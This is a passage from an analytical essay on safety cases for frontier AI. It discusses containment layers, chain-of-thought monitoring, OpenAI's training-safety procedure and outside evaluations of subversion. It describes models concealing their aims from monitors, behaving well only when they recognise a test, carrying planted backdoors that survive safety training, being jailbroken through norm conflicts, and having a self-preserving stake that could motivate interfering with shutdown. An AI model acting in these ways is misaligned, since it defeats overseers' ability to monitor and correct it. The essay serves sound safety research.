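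OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a defence of this kind, with layers meant to reduce dependence on any single safeguard. Sandboxes limit what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break through these layers, which gives better evidence than random testing but covers only the routes those models can find.

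Other layers depend partly on the model. OpenAI can monitor a model more reliably when it states an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. A model disposed to conceal its aims could therefore get past both the monitor and its alignment training, which is supposed to make it act as people intend. Multiplying the failure rates of these two layers would make the system look safer than it is.

### When the safeguard is the system's own restraint

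Developers may also rely on an AI system not to tamper with its monitor even though it could. The sceptic will ask what protects this disposition. If the answer is a further disposition not to tamper with the first, the sceptic can ask the same question about that one, and so on without end.

A single disposition can stop this regress if it covers itself. A system disposed not to weaken any of its safeguards, including this disposition, would not try to weaken it. This restraint also differs from a lock, because the sceptic's argument depends on an agent with a reason to search for an interferer, and a system with no wish to get round its monitor is not searching for a way to do so. If nobody else is searching either, the relevant risk is an accident.

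But the disposition only stops the system itself from interfering. Other people, other AI systems and further training could still mask or remove it. Developers also need evidence that the system has the disposition, but a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass many of the same tests.

Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, doubts that current training produces such a firm disposition. Developers train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and he describes each of these as a disposition. Helpfulness, for example, includes a disposition to carry out users' instructions. He argues that most attacks using malicious prompts exploit conflicts between these norms. An attacker might present a dangerous request as material for a safety course, so that refusing seems unhelpful. In the terms used for poisons and antidotes, the attacker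 can make the model's helpfulness mask its harmlessness with a prompt alone.

Millière thinks people are generally better at resisting such attacks than models are, because people can stop and consider which norm matters more in the circumstances. He thinks alignment training gives models only "shallow behavioral dispositions" to respond safely to particular prompts. He adds that newer models, which reason before they answer, have not solved the problem and may have new weaknesses. Deliberation doesn't always protect people either, since fraudsters sometimes persuade careful people to hand over their savings.

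Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, uses Aristotle to describe what a deeper disposition would be. Aristotle distinguished a virtuous person, whose feelings agree with what is right, from someone who does the right thing despite an inclination to do otherwise. The two may act the same way. Zare likewise argues that a model's outputs in a sample of conditions are not enough to identify the disposition behind them.

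Zare proposes disturbing a model's internal activity for a sustained period, then stopping and checking whether the model returns to appropriate behaviour in situations that do not repeat the original prompt or reward. Investigators would run the same test on a control model that behaved equally well in evaluations for a different reason, such as having learned to respond to signs that it was being tested. If both models recovered in the same way, the investigators could not conclude that only one of them had the deeper disposition.

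A disposition that restores itself after a disturbance is close to what the developer needs to stop the regress. But Zare warns that recovery shows only that a disposition is stable, and a vicious one can be just as stable. Zare cites 2024 experiments in which Hubinger and colleagues planted hidden bad behaviour in models, and it survived safety training. Training the models against attacks could even teach them to hide the behaviour. Recovery from disturbances that investigators chose would also be limited evidence that the disposition would recover from those an attacker would choose.

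Zare separates how an agent responds to a situation from how accurately the agent perceives it, which suggests that deception could defeat even a good and stable disposition. An honest bookkeeper may pay a convincingly forged invoice without becoming any less honest. A model with an equally firm disposition could help with a crime that someone had described as an authorised security test.

According to Zare, character also requires things that current language models lack, including a stake in their own continued operation. Zare acknowledges that a self-preserving system can be dangerous. Such a stake might make a system's dispositions more stable, but it could also give the system a reason to interfere with anyone able to switch it off.

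The regress is easier to stop with a safeguard that does not depend on the system's restraint, such as the lack of a network connection. Such a safeguard may be needed even if the system has good intentions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in late 2026 that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

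### What a safety case has to establish

Safety cases have a longer history in industries such as aviation and nuclear power than in AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers of the most advanced AI systems to explain why those systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares this newer use with established practice in safety science, where the argument concerns a system in a given context.

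The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, uses a similar definition. As Anthropic quotes it, a safety case is an argument that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case can answer the sceptic only if its description of the environment specifies which attackers it includes, what they know and what they can do.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, mainly proposes that developers prepare structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run, in which a frontier model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be difficult. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines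 do not cover deployment.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The safety argument must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another team member then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, to which the team running the training must respond. Any senior reviewer can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could undermine the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start a plan to pause all affected runs.

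The UK definition states the conclusion that a safety case must support, and OpenAI's procedure provides ways to find and act on mistakes in the argument. The dissent and the pause plan are useful replies to the sceptic because they allow for interferers that people have not yet considered and that the argument therefore does not cover. They work only if OpenAI discovers a new interferer before that interferer causes serious harm.

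thezvi calls OpenAI's full set of guidelines "a good aspirational list" but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of thezvi's worries is about "the enumeration pattern". An argument that answers a list of known risks has the same weakness as a definition of poison that lists antidotes, since an intelligent opponent will look for something that is not on the list.

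In November 2026 OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. It said it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and therefore believed it should train frontier models without live internet access. As models gain wider access during deployment, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls around the system. Its argument therefore depends more on the model's dispositions during deployment, when outsiders can interact with the model and it has access to more of the world.

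Outside evaluators are to check some of the evidence about those dispositions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, although their access falls short of what Altman had promised. They will assess four claims about subversion, which here means working covertly against the developer's intentions:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
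- Strong tests do not lead models to attempt it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Investigators could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The value of the evidence from tests and internal use depends on the claim about detection, because a lack of observed attempts means little if observers would have missed them. Altman and Brockman propose that a company must show adequate safeguards before its models pass each agreed level of ability, and that the requirements for the first level should focus on whether people can monitor the models. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable.
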